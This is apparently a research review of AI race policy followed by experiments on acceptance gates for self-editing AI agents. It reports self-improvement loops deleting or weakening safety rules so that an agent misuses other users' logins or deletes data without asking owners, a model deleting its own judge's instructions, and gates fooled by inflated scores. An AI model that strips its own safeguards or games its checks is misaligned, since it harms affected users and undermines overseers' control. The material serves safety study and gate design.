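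On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

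The subscribers' claim is so far only an allegation, but a joint slowdown does raise a legal problem, because it delays better products and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

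OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up. In Gan's model, even raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster.

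OpenAI then proposed a limit on capability itself. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model.

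Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not propose a level for the first limit. They also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Those gaps matter because a lab that secretly passed a common limit would gain a lead over every lab that respected it.

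Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, when it has learned only to predict text, so it doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan argued that labs could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

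Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how large this gap might be. Among models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading private models, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a fixed cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A cap could still be better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, according to a commenter from the AI evaluation group METR quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

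A law could bind every US developer without requiring them to agree among themselves. As of December 4, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

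A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). It had not become law either. No US law would directly bind developers in China, and President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

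The third major proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is closest to Gan's common rule because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, the length of the whole race in Gan's main scenario.

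## Experiments comparing strict and lenient gates in self-editing agents

Researchers can directly measure how much improvement a strict gate prevents by letting copies of the same system edit themselves under different gates, then scoring the final versions on held-out tasks. In five studies that did this, strict gates almost always made fewer false acceptances than lenient ones, but they did not always produce a better system. Some strict gates matched the greedy gate's final score, some fell well short, and one accepted no changes.

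### One large improvement among useless edits

ZayxShawn tested an easy case for a strict gate. Small language models solved school maths problems by following a written instruction that included a planted sentence, which badly hurt their accuracy. In each round, another model suggested one edit to the instruction. Removing the planted sentence greatly improved accuracy, while most other edits had no effect or lowered it. The gates used the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn checked their decisions on 120 others.

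The strict gate, PACE, treats the test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and counts only problems that just one of the two versions solves. On each of these, it bets half its current stake on the candidate, so the stake grows by half when the candidate wins and falls by half when it loses. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance that the gate ever accepts it is at most 1 in 20.

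With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both gates gained 57 percentage points. The greedy gate accepted 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them were false acceptances, most of which did harm. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. With a model twice that size, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate 54, because harmful edits caused large drops in some greedy runs. ZayxShawn considers that difference within the noise, because each gate had only five runs. PACE also tested about 18% fewer problems, because it could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

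PACE still made no false acceptances when ZayxShawn varied its significance level from 1% to 10% and the size of the test from 20 to 80 problems. In those runs, between 33% and 53% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false.

An improvement of 57 points, however, is easy to detect. When a milder fault lowered performance by 18 points, the greedy gate recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14, although 17% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were harmful. On 40 problems, an 18-point gain means about seven more wins than losses on average, and PACE requires at least eight more to accept a change.

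### Similar final scores with far fewer errors

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, reading questions that need arithmetic, and coding problems. They used two language models on each kind of task, which gave six combinations, and ran every gate five times for 30 rounds in each. These are the averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were worse or no better | Better candidates accepted |
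|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |
| Total error budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Total error budget, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

TRUST, which limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, had the highest average gain. Its lead of 1.2 points over the greedy gate is small compared with the variation between runs, and the greedy gate finished higher in two of the six combinations. PACE made slightly fewer errors than TRUST but ended a little below the greedy gate.

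In an average run, the true score under the greedy gate at some stage fell 5 points below a level it had already reached, compared with less than 0.1 points under TRUST. These drops matter mainly if people use the system throughout the run, rather than the developer using only the final version.

In a longer experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model suggested changes to a program that predicts whether a particular type of forest covers a piece of land. It suggested up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The gates used the same 2,000 or 10,000 test examples in every round, and the researchers measured the true gains on 50,000 others. They ran each gate 30 times with each test size.

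| Gate | Gain, 2,000 examples | False acceptances in 30 runs | Gain, 10,000 examples | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| 5% budget split evenly over the run | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues found that up to 20.7% of acceptances were false under the lenient methods they tried. REUSE made no false acceptances, and its final gain was within 0.04 points of the best at both test sizes. The greedy gate made 75 false acceptances and still finished level with REUSE, so those errors can't have done much lasting damage. Sun and colleagues also gave the proposer 20,000 separate examples to learn from, so it could discard many poor ideas before they reached the gate.

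### Strict enough to stop improvement

The lowest gains in both tables belong to gates that limit the chance of even one false acceptance over a whole run. Wu and colleagues examined the cost of this limit in simulations where they knew every candidate's true effect. A candidate had about a 25% chance of being a strong improvement, a 20% chance of a gain of 0.05, a 30% chance of no effect and about a 25% chance of a loss of 0.10. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds in each of four settings. In two of the settings, earlier successes made further strong improvements more likely. The results for the other two were:

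| Size of a strong gain | Gate | Good changes accepted per run | Final gain | Comparisons per run | Runs with a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Separate 5% tests | 5.4 | 1.30 | 5,960 | 3.95% |
| 0.25 | 5% budget for the run | 5.0 | 1.25 | 7,135 | 0.15% |
| 0.10 | Separate 5% tests | 1.3 | 0.12 | 6,524 | 3.95% |
| 0.10 | 5% budget for the run | 0.3 | 0.03 | 6,737 | 0.15% |

The budget lowered the final gain and increased testing in all four settings. When strong gains were only 0.10, it eliminated about three quarters of the progress, partly because the underlying test is weak at detecting gains of that size. It prevented almost no harm, because the separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000.

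In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one version of the budget accepted no changes and the other accepted three in 900 rounds. By the paper's averages, each of those three changes raised the score by about 26 to 29 points, roughly what TRUST gained over a whole run on the same tasks. So a single edit could deliver nearly all the available improvement.

This explains how TRUST could reject 86% of the better candidates without falling behind. Once a gate has accepted the one or two edits that matter most, rejecting the rest does little harm. In the 27 runs where the budget blocked those edits as well, the system did not change.

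Systems with planted faults are especially likely to have one edit that matters this much. In a system that improves through many small steps, rejecting 86% of the better candidates could reduce the total improvement far more.

### How much testing a strict gate needs

Wu and colleagues also measured the downside of strictness in a numerical task. A program estimates the area under each of 36 curves, and each self-modification changes the number of slices it divides a curve into. An estimate is correct if its error is within a set tolerance. The lenient gate accepts a candidate that does better on eight randomly drawn curves. The strict gates follow this screening with up to 1,024 further comparisons. Wu and colleagues again did 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

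| Gate | Final success, tolerance 0.001 | Comparisons | Final success, tolerance 0.0001 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 75.8% | 320 | 61.0% | 320 |
| Screening and separate 5% tests | 77.7% | 2,634 | 61.0% | 859 |
| Screening and a 5% budget for the run | 77.7% | 2,848 | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| Reject everything | 47.2% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs, but the average run ended less than 2 points below the strict gates, which made no errors. The error budget needed 8.9 times as many comparisons to close that gap, and it did no better than the separate tests. Rejecting every change lowered the result by about 30 points.

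At the tighter tolerance, screening made no errors in 80,000 rounds, so the extra tests had no errors to catch. A worse setting must almost never have solved a curve that the better one missed, since otherwise eight draws would sometimes have favoured it by luck. Even a very short test is enough when bad candidates never look good.

How much nine times as much testing slows a round depends on how long the rest of the round takes. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, let a simple procedure propose new learning rates, and tested each proposed version on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The training took more than four hours, and each test took about half a minute.

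The gate accepted a lower learning rate, which raised accuracy on a separate set of images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the test, so the gate rejected it. A later check on 12,804 other images estimated its true advantage at 0.04 points. The strict gate therefore required about a minute of testing and gave up almost no accuracy. It had no advantage over an ordinary 5% test, which would have made the same two decisions. For an agent that needs an hour for each test task, a ninefold increase in testing could take longer than all the rest of the work.

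### A comparison over whole runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and methods before starting their main experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Language models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. Depending on the experiment, they sorted questions by the kind of answer needed, sorted messages from bank customers, or solved school maths problems. The gate reused the same 16, 64 or 256 tasks in every round, and 600 held-out tasks measured the true gain. The figures are average gains in percentage points over eight runs:

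| Gate and number of test tasks | Questions, smaller model | Questions, larger model | Bank messages | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5% test, 16 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Greedy, 64 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 5% test, 64 | 14.6 | 13.6 | −0.2 | 2.7 |
| Greedy, 256 | 24.2 | 20.4 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 tasks, the 5% test gave up 7.4 points on question sorting with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. This loss was almost inevitable because, to pass, a candidate must win at least five more tasks than it loses, which is a measured gain of at least 31 points. In 16 runs on question sorting, the gate accepted only three changes.

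On the bank messages, no gate produced a worthwhile gain, so a gate that accepted nothing did as well as any. On the maths problems with 64 tasks, the 5% test finished ahead of the greedy gate, which had accepted 27 changes, 15 of them harmful. The results there varied a lot between runs.

Hu and Tang also tried a version of the Bayes threshold that used an earlier run to estimate how good the candidates usually were. Another gate picked the best candidate on half the tasks and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 tasks, these gates finished on average 2.1 and 1.6 points below the greedy gate, though both differences could be due to chance. The study could reliably detect an improvement from the Bayes threshold only if it was about 3 points or more, so we can't rule out a smaller one.

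Testing on more tasks was the simplest way to improve results. With 256 tasks instead of 16, the greedy gate gained another 10.5 points on question sorting with the smaller model and 6.4 with the larger, but required 16 times as much testing. None of the stricter rules improved results nearly as much.

### Measured gains overstate real ones

Even when a lenient gate produces a good system, its records can greatly overstate how good that system is. A candidate's score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so a gate that picks the highest of several scores tends to pick luckier candidates. Because the gate reuses the same tasks, the winner's score stays inflated.

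In Hu and Tang's greedy runs with 16 tasks, the final version's score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scores were also inflated with newer models. When a newer model started from an already good instruction, 16-task runs showed gains of 14.8 points on question sorting and 11.7 on bank messages, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

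Hu and Tang found the same effect in GEPA, a program that improves a language model's instructions by having another model study its mistakes. They started GEPA from instructions it had already improved and gave it 16 tasks for choosing between versions. It reported further gains of 25 points on each kind of task, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 tasks, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, while the true gains were 0.8 and 1.9. These errors affect the scores GEPA uses to choose a version, but not its published results, which come from separate test sets.

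Another such program, MIPROv2, returned instructions for the bank messages that were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting instructions, although its own scores implied a 5-point gain.

A developer can correct the reported gain without making the gate stricter. Hu and Tang scored the starting version and the current one on 64 tasks that the gate had never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. For a 16-task run, the extra scoring increases the amount of testing by only a tenth. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points, which would take a few hundred tasks.

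Large test sets keep the overstatement small. The greedy gate overstated its final gain by about 0.4 points with Sun and colleagues' 2,000 examples, and by less than 0.2 points with 10,000.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they tested gates under very different conditions.

The share of harmful candidates changes during a run. In most of Hu and Tang's question-sorting experiments, every rewrite of the short starting instruction improved it, and in the others three quarters did. Later rewrites lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 13.5 points on average. A strict gate at the start therefore risks blocking the best change of the run, while a lenient gate later receives mostly harmful ones. REUSE is more lenient at the start than an even split of the error budget, giving each first-round comparison a share about 50 times as large. This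 probably helped REUSE gain 7.02 points, compared with 2.35 for the even split, but it can't be the whole explanation because REUSE soon becomes the stricter of the two.

In ZayxShawn's experiments without a planted fault, where nothing large was left to find, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The smallest model lost about 5 points under this gate, while PACE accepted almost nothing and stayed at the starting level.

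Large gains are also much easier to tell from luck than small ones. Sunaryono (2026) measured this in *BRIDGE* for updates to ordinary prediction models, which do not edit themselves. Of the changes a greedy gate accepted with a measured gain of at most half a point, between 38% and 64% turned out to be worse or no better on new data. Of those with a measured gain above 2 points, at most 4% did.

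A strict gate is therefore most useful when the remaining gains are small, which is also when it misses the most real improvements. A larger test reduces both problems. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the evenly split budget finished almost 5 points behind the greedy gate with 2,000 examples but only 0.3 points behind with 10,000, so the choice between those gates hardly mattered with the larger test.

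Reusing the test tasks makes it harder to predict how a gate will do over a whole run. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on 16 fresh tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by about half a point, and the Bayes threshold raised it by 0.3 points. The Bayes threshold lost this advantage over whole runs with reused tasks. One possible reason is that luck had raised the incumbent's score by nearly 14 points on average after ten rounds with 16 tasks. A new candidate would have to beat that inflated score on the same tasks, so the greedy gate would become stricter under the same rule. Hu and Tang didn't isolate this effect.

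Finally, some studies count every false acceptance equally, even when the change does nothing. In Hu and Tang's question-sorting runs with the larger model, the greedy gate accepted 16 harmful changes when it used 256 test tasks and three when it used 16. It still finished 6.4 points higher with the larger test, because it also accepted many more good changes and only three of the 16 harmful ones lowered the score by more than about 2 points. In ZayxShawn's experiments without a planted fault, every change the greedy gate accepted for the largest model was a false acceptance, but the model's accuracy stayed the same.

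Sunaryono counts a tie as a failure because replacing a working model has costs and risks, which matter more for a hospital's diagnostic software than for a prompt that a developer can restore in seconds.

### Rare and severe harm

In all these experiments, a bad change lowers accuracy somewhat, and the developer can undo it by going back to a saved version. Among Gao and colleagues' six combinations, the largest average drop under the greedy gate was 8.5 points. The results therefore apply to decisions where a harmful change loses about as much as a good one gains. They don't show which gate is best when the loss from a harmful change could be thousands of times larger.

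The tests would also miss most rare failures. If a change causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, there is only about a 6% chance that Hu and Tang's 600 held-out tasks would trigger it. Sun and colleagues' 50,000 examples would trigger it about five times, but five failures would lower the average score by just 0.01 points, which a 1-point gain on other tasks would hide.

Researchers need tasks that can reveal severe harm to compare how much of it different gates allow. Even those tasks may not reveal it if another safeguard hides the damage at first, as in the experiments by So and colleagues.

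## Experiments on undoing changes and on what tests miss

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, by De Wang and Peng Qi of the software company Uniphore, measures how much a developer restores by going back to a saved version. Their agent works for a simulated airline, where it talks to customers and changes their bookings in a database.

### What a rollback restores

The agent and the simulated customers behave slightly differently on each run. Two runs of the unchanged agent gave the same result on only 95% of the 20 held-out tasks, so we can't expect undoing a change to match the original agent's results more closely than that.

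Wang and Qi edited the agent's prompt and then put back a saved copy of the old one. The results matched the original agent's on 95% of tasks, the same rate as for an unchanged agent. They then hid the old prompt and asked a language model to write an undo. A developer who retrains a model without saving its old weights is in a similar position. The model's three attempts were tested on a different set of tasks, where two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other 98% of the time. The attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of these tasks, an average shortfall of 16 percentage points. The attempts were close rewrites of one another, so they are evidence about only one kind of undo.

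The gate rejected all three attempts, which points to a drawback of strictness that the break-even formulas leave out. A saved version can be restored without passing the gate. If there isn't one, a repair has to pass like any other candidate, and a gate that rarely accepts improvements will rarely accept repairs. If a gate accepts a real 7.5-point gain 8% of the time, a repair worth 7.5 points will need 12 or 13 attempts on average.

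Rolling back a change doesn't reverse what the agent did while the change was in place. Wang and Qi ran three accepted changes on 50 tasks. Each altered the results of 24% to 28% of tasks, compared with 8% between two runs of the unchanged agent. After subtracting that noise, the changes gave about 17% of customers a different outcome. The average score barely moved because, of the 38 altered results in total, 18 were better and 20 were worse.

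The 17% measures how far a change reaches, not how much damage it does. Nearly half of the altered results were improvements, and a customer whose request failed can often ask again. But some effects, such as a refund to the wrong person, are hard to reverse, and avoiding them can make waiting worthwhile.

More complicated changes are harder to undo. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 600 changes to a simulated harness, each with its own undo. Of these changes, 478 improved the system, but the undo failed for 197 of those when the researchers tried it from varied starting states.

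| Part of the system changed | Changes that helped | Undo failed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Event listeners (code that responds to events) | 100 | 9 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Files and network connections | 61 | 35 |
| Middleware (processing steps that run in a fixed order) | 76 | 75 |

Many of these failures happened because the model had too few undo commands. When given more, including one that restores the order of middleware, it repaired 180 of the 197 within four attempts. The high failure rate for middleware therefore doesn't prove that such changes are irreversible.

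Saved copies worked better here too, but became less reliable as the system kept changing. On 300 other changes, Sah and colleagues made a second, legitimate change before trying to undo only the first. Restoring saved copies of the affected parts always worked if the second change was elsewhere, but only 53% of the time if it touched the same part. Undos written by the model worked 81% and 44% of the time, respectively. Restoring the whole system never worked, because it also erased the second change. A developer who notices a fault early therefore has a better chance of removing it cleanly, and less damage to deal with.

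Undoing changes to memory is a further problem because an agent may already have used a bad entry to write summaries. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to cover those summaries as well as the original entry.

### Gates that fail without an error

A developer can undo a bad change only after it is detected, and an automatic judge is often the first to detect it. Wang and Qi measure such a judge's reliability by its agreement with a trusted check, on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this measure verifier strength. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0, even if that verdict is usually right.

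On 80 airline conversations, a language model judge scored 0.70 against a program that mainly checked the final state of the database. The judge passed 10% of the failed conversations and rejected 21% of the successful ones. Another check, which compared the agent's actions with a list of expected ones, scored 0.67 but passed 21% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes. Judges with similar scores can therefore suit different values of c, but with only 20 distinct tasks, the difference in error rates here could be due to chance.

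One of the company's own judges, which scored the diversity of data for retraining a model, had stopped working without anyone noticing. A low score kept the data out of training. The judge's instructions were to give a lower score when a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score however unbalanced the data were. In the configuration the company was using, it returned 0.25 in all 40 runs, with no error message.

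Making such a gate stricter can't repair it, because it accepts all the data at any cutoff below 0.25 and rejects all of it at any cutoff above that. Two quick tests can catch the fault. One removes the property that the judge is supposed to assess and checks whether the score changes. The other checks that settings the judge depends on, such as a required answer format, take effect. Replacing the vague instruction with a numerical rule also worked. The judge then gave very unbalanced data a low score in 30 out of 30 runs, compared with none before.

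The fault can be worse when a system edits its own judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model was supposed to improve a judge's instructions but deleted them. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the gate chose that version as the best. The paper recommends simple mechanical checks that can overrule a judge's approval. Pu and colleagues report a similar case, where an evaluator changed along with the skills it was assessing. After the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost every case.

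Even an evaluator that works may be too optimistic about particular changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) reports a simulation in which an over-optimistic evaluator approved harmful changes in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. When the approval gate corrected for this optimism by comparing the evaluator with a trusted check, it approved no harmful changes. Lonkar built the simulation to show this problem, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

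How much a better judge helps also depends on the candidates. Wang and Qi randomly reversed a perfect judge's verdicts at increasing rates. Once the verdicts were pure noise, the judge's choices were 6.7 points worse on average, although the test was too small to rule out chance. Even the perfect judge's choice was only 6.9 points better than the average candidate, which limited how much random verdicts could worsen the result.

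### Which changes may go live without a person

Wang and Qi propose that a change may go live without a person's approval only if the developer has kept the old version, measured the judge's strength, and found it high enough. If either the old version or the measurement is missing, the platform refuses and records why.

On their platform, edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills (stored instructions for particular tasks) can go live automatically. Updates to a model's weights need a person's approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the only available judges are the kind that failed silently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter, advising that weight updates be kept out of production systems and that a person review each new skill.

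The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits, not changes to weights, tools or skills. They also wrote the rule after building the platform, and their data don't establish how strong a judge has to be.

The rule has a more serious gap. A safeguard written into a prompt can be restored as quickly as any other prompt text, so if the system deletes it and a good judge sees no harm, the rule lets the deletion take effect.

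### Why deleting a safeguard can look harmless

So and colleagues studied such deletions in 411 improvement loops, with ten gate rules and two simulated environments. In one environment, an agent's notes contain login details for several apps, and in some tasks one of those logins belongs to another user. Four written safeguards overlap. The first labels each login with its owner. The second tells the agent to use a login only if it matches the requester's own. The third tells it to check the account after logging in, and the fourth tells it never to act on someone else's account.

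The researchers measured how often the agent misused a login under every combination of safeguards. These are some of the results for the model used in the loops, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and for the weaker Qwen3-30B:

| Safeguards left | Misuse, DeepSeek | Misuse, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 13% |
| Matching rule only | 1% | 60% |
| Ban on using others' accounts only | 17% | 47% |
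| Account check only | 42% | 40% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

With DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the matching rule is enough. If the system deletes the labels, the matching rule still prevents nearly all misuse, so a test shows almost no difference. But the labels can no longer protect the system if it later loses the matching rule. This gradual loss is what So and colleagues call masked erosion.

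When another safeguard still worked, a deletion caused new misuse in only 1.6% of the tasks designed to tempt the agent. The gate compared versions on 40 tasks, about four of which were of this kind, so new misuse would have appeared in about 6% of its decisions.

Most of the loops proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in every round. They show how gates respond to repeated proposals of this kind, but don't measure how often such proposals occur in real systems. After up to eight rounds with the login tasks, the greedy gate had left the agent unprotected in five of six loops, and in four of those it had no safeguards left. The 5% significance test left the agent unprotected in none of its six loops but, as described earlier, it accepted a real 7.5-point improvement only 8% of the time.

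Even the strict gate mostly slows the erosion. The researchers project that if the loops kept proposing a deletion every round, the chance of the agent being left unprotected under this gate would be less than 1% after eight rounds, 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

The table also shows why the final version from the loop described earlier misused logins 2.5% of the time with DeepSeek but 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. That version had kept only the matching rule, which Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, doesn't follow reliably. The danger depends on moving to a model that needs the missing safeguard, and few developers would choose Qwen3-30B for this work because it solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. With two stronger models, final versions that were still safe under DeepSeek misused logins only 2.5 percentage points more often if they came from the more lenient gates than from the strict one.

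### When a larger test protects less

A significance test is good at blocking changes that pass by luck, but it can't block a change that really does raise the score by deleting a safeguard.

In the other environment, an agent clears out old data and must ask the owner before deleting anything. To control how much this safeguard lowered the agent's success rate, So and colleagues made some owners never reply, which caused the agent to fail those tasks. They then tried the 5% test with batches of different sizes.

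| Success lost because of the safeguard | Loops left unprotected, 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Not tested | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 points | Not tested | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not tested |

A candidate with no losses needs at least five wins to pass. If the safeguard lowers the score by 15 points, a candidate that deletes it wins about three tasks in a batch of 20, which is too few. In a batch of 40 it wins between five and six, which is often enough to pass. A larger test detects smaller gains, so it lets the system delete safeguards that lower the score by less.

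The 120-task batches repeated tasks from a pool of only 60, which probably exaggerated the effect. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

More testing is therefore more cautious only about harms that the tests measure. In a version of this environment where each danger had only one safeguard, the researchers added an audit that ran each candidate up to 120 times on dangerous tasks. The audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, and all six loops kept every safeguard. With the overlapping login safeguards, the same audit also kept all six loops protected, but five finished one deletion away from losing that protection.

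### Protecting the safeguards directly

A developer can protect safeguards without making every other change harder to accept. One way is to freeze the safety text and let the system edit everything else. Another is to run a removal test, in which the developer temporarily removes each remaining safeguard in turn and accepts a candidate only if the others still prevent harm.

So and colleagues compared these methods in a setting where safeguards were especially burdensome, because the agent had only three steps to finish each clean-up task. The starting version solved 27% of ordinary tasks. Both remedies used the greedy gate for everything else.

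| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Success on ordinary tasks | Harm on dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 100% | 29% |
| 5% significance test | 4 of 6 | 100% | 13% |
| Greedy, with the ask-the-owner rule frozen | 0 of 6 | 95% | 0% |
| Greedy, with removal tests | 0 of 6 | 65% | 0% |

Freezing one rule did better here than a stricter gate for everything. Whether either remedy is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous tasks are and how bad a harm is compared with a lost success. Suppose one task in ten is dangerous, and count only successes on the ordinary tasks. Compared with the greedy gate, freezing the rule prevents about 2.9 harms in every 100 tasks and gives up 4.9 successes, so it is worthwhile if a harm is more than 1.7 times as bad as a lost success. The removal tests prevent the same harms but give up about 32 successes, so a harm would have to be more than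 about 11 times as bad. If only one task in a hundred is dangerous, the threshold for freezing the rule rises to nearly 19 times.

Success also rose with the safety text frozen when a language model could freely rewrite the login instructions. The four loops with frozen safety text finished with 72.5% success on average, compared with 60% for three greedy loops and 40% at the start. There were few loops, but the results show no sign that protecting the safety text held back other progress.

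Both remedies have gaps. A developer can freeze a safeguard only if they know which text contains it. In one loop with frozen rules, the system added a tip elsewhere telling the agent not to waste steps on extra account checks. The removal tests check whether a safeguard is present but miss some changes in its wording. In all three loops with free rewriting, the system weakened the matching rule without failing these tests.

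The optimiser GEPA showed a related problem. It kept every safety rule word for word in all three runs, but in two of them it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. This caused no misuse with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs with the two final versions, compared with none of 80 with the starting version.

### Losses too small for one comparison

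Ordinary performance can also erode even when every change passes the test. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which one language model edits the harness of another. In one run on 103 research questions, the success rate peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and fell to 49.5% by the end of round 15.

The gate counted a question as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Suppose an edit lowers the success rate of each attempt from 90% to 70%. The chance of at least one success in two attempts falls only from 99% to 91%, so the gate will usually detect no change. Several such edits can then add up to a large loss.

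In another run, five consecutive edits each added a reminder to follow some rule. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder cut it to 80.7%.

Keeping separate versions for different kinds of questions avoided the decline in the first example, and the success rate reached 87.4%. HarnessX measured these rates on the same questions it used to choose edits, so the rates may overstate performance on new questions.

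Lonkar suggests comparing important abilities with a fixed older version instead of the latest one. Small losses that would each pass alone then count together, so a gate that allows a loss of 2 points will block the next change before the total goes much beyond that.

### How the loss depends on the type of change

The loss from a harmful change, c, is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the days until rollback, plus any damage the rollback can't repair. Suppose a good change gains 10 in total, and a harmful one loses 1 a day and leaves no lasting damage. We can compare policies using the gates in the first break-even example. If the developer restores the old version after two days, the loss is 0.2 times the gain, and the best policy is to accept everything. If the developer restores it after 30 days, the loss is 3 times the gain, and the looser gate is best. After 200 days, the loss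 is 20 times the gain, and the best policy is to refuse everything.

A masked deletion can last that long because the score gives nobody a reason to look for it. Its true loss also depends on later decisions. The version that kept only the matching rule misused logins 2.5% of the time under test. If there is a 10% chance that someone will later run it with the weaker model, the expected rate is

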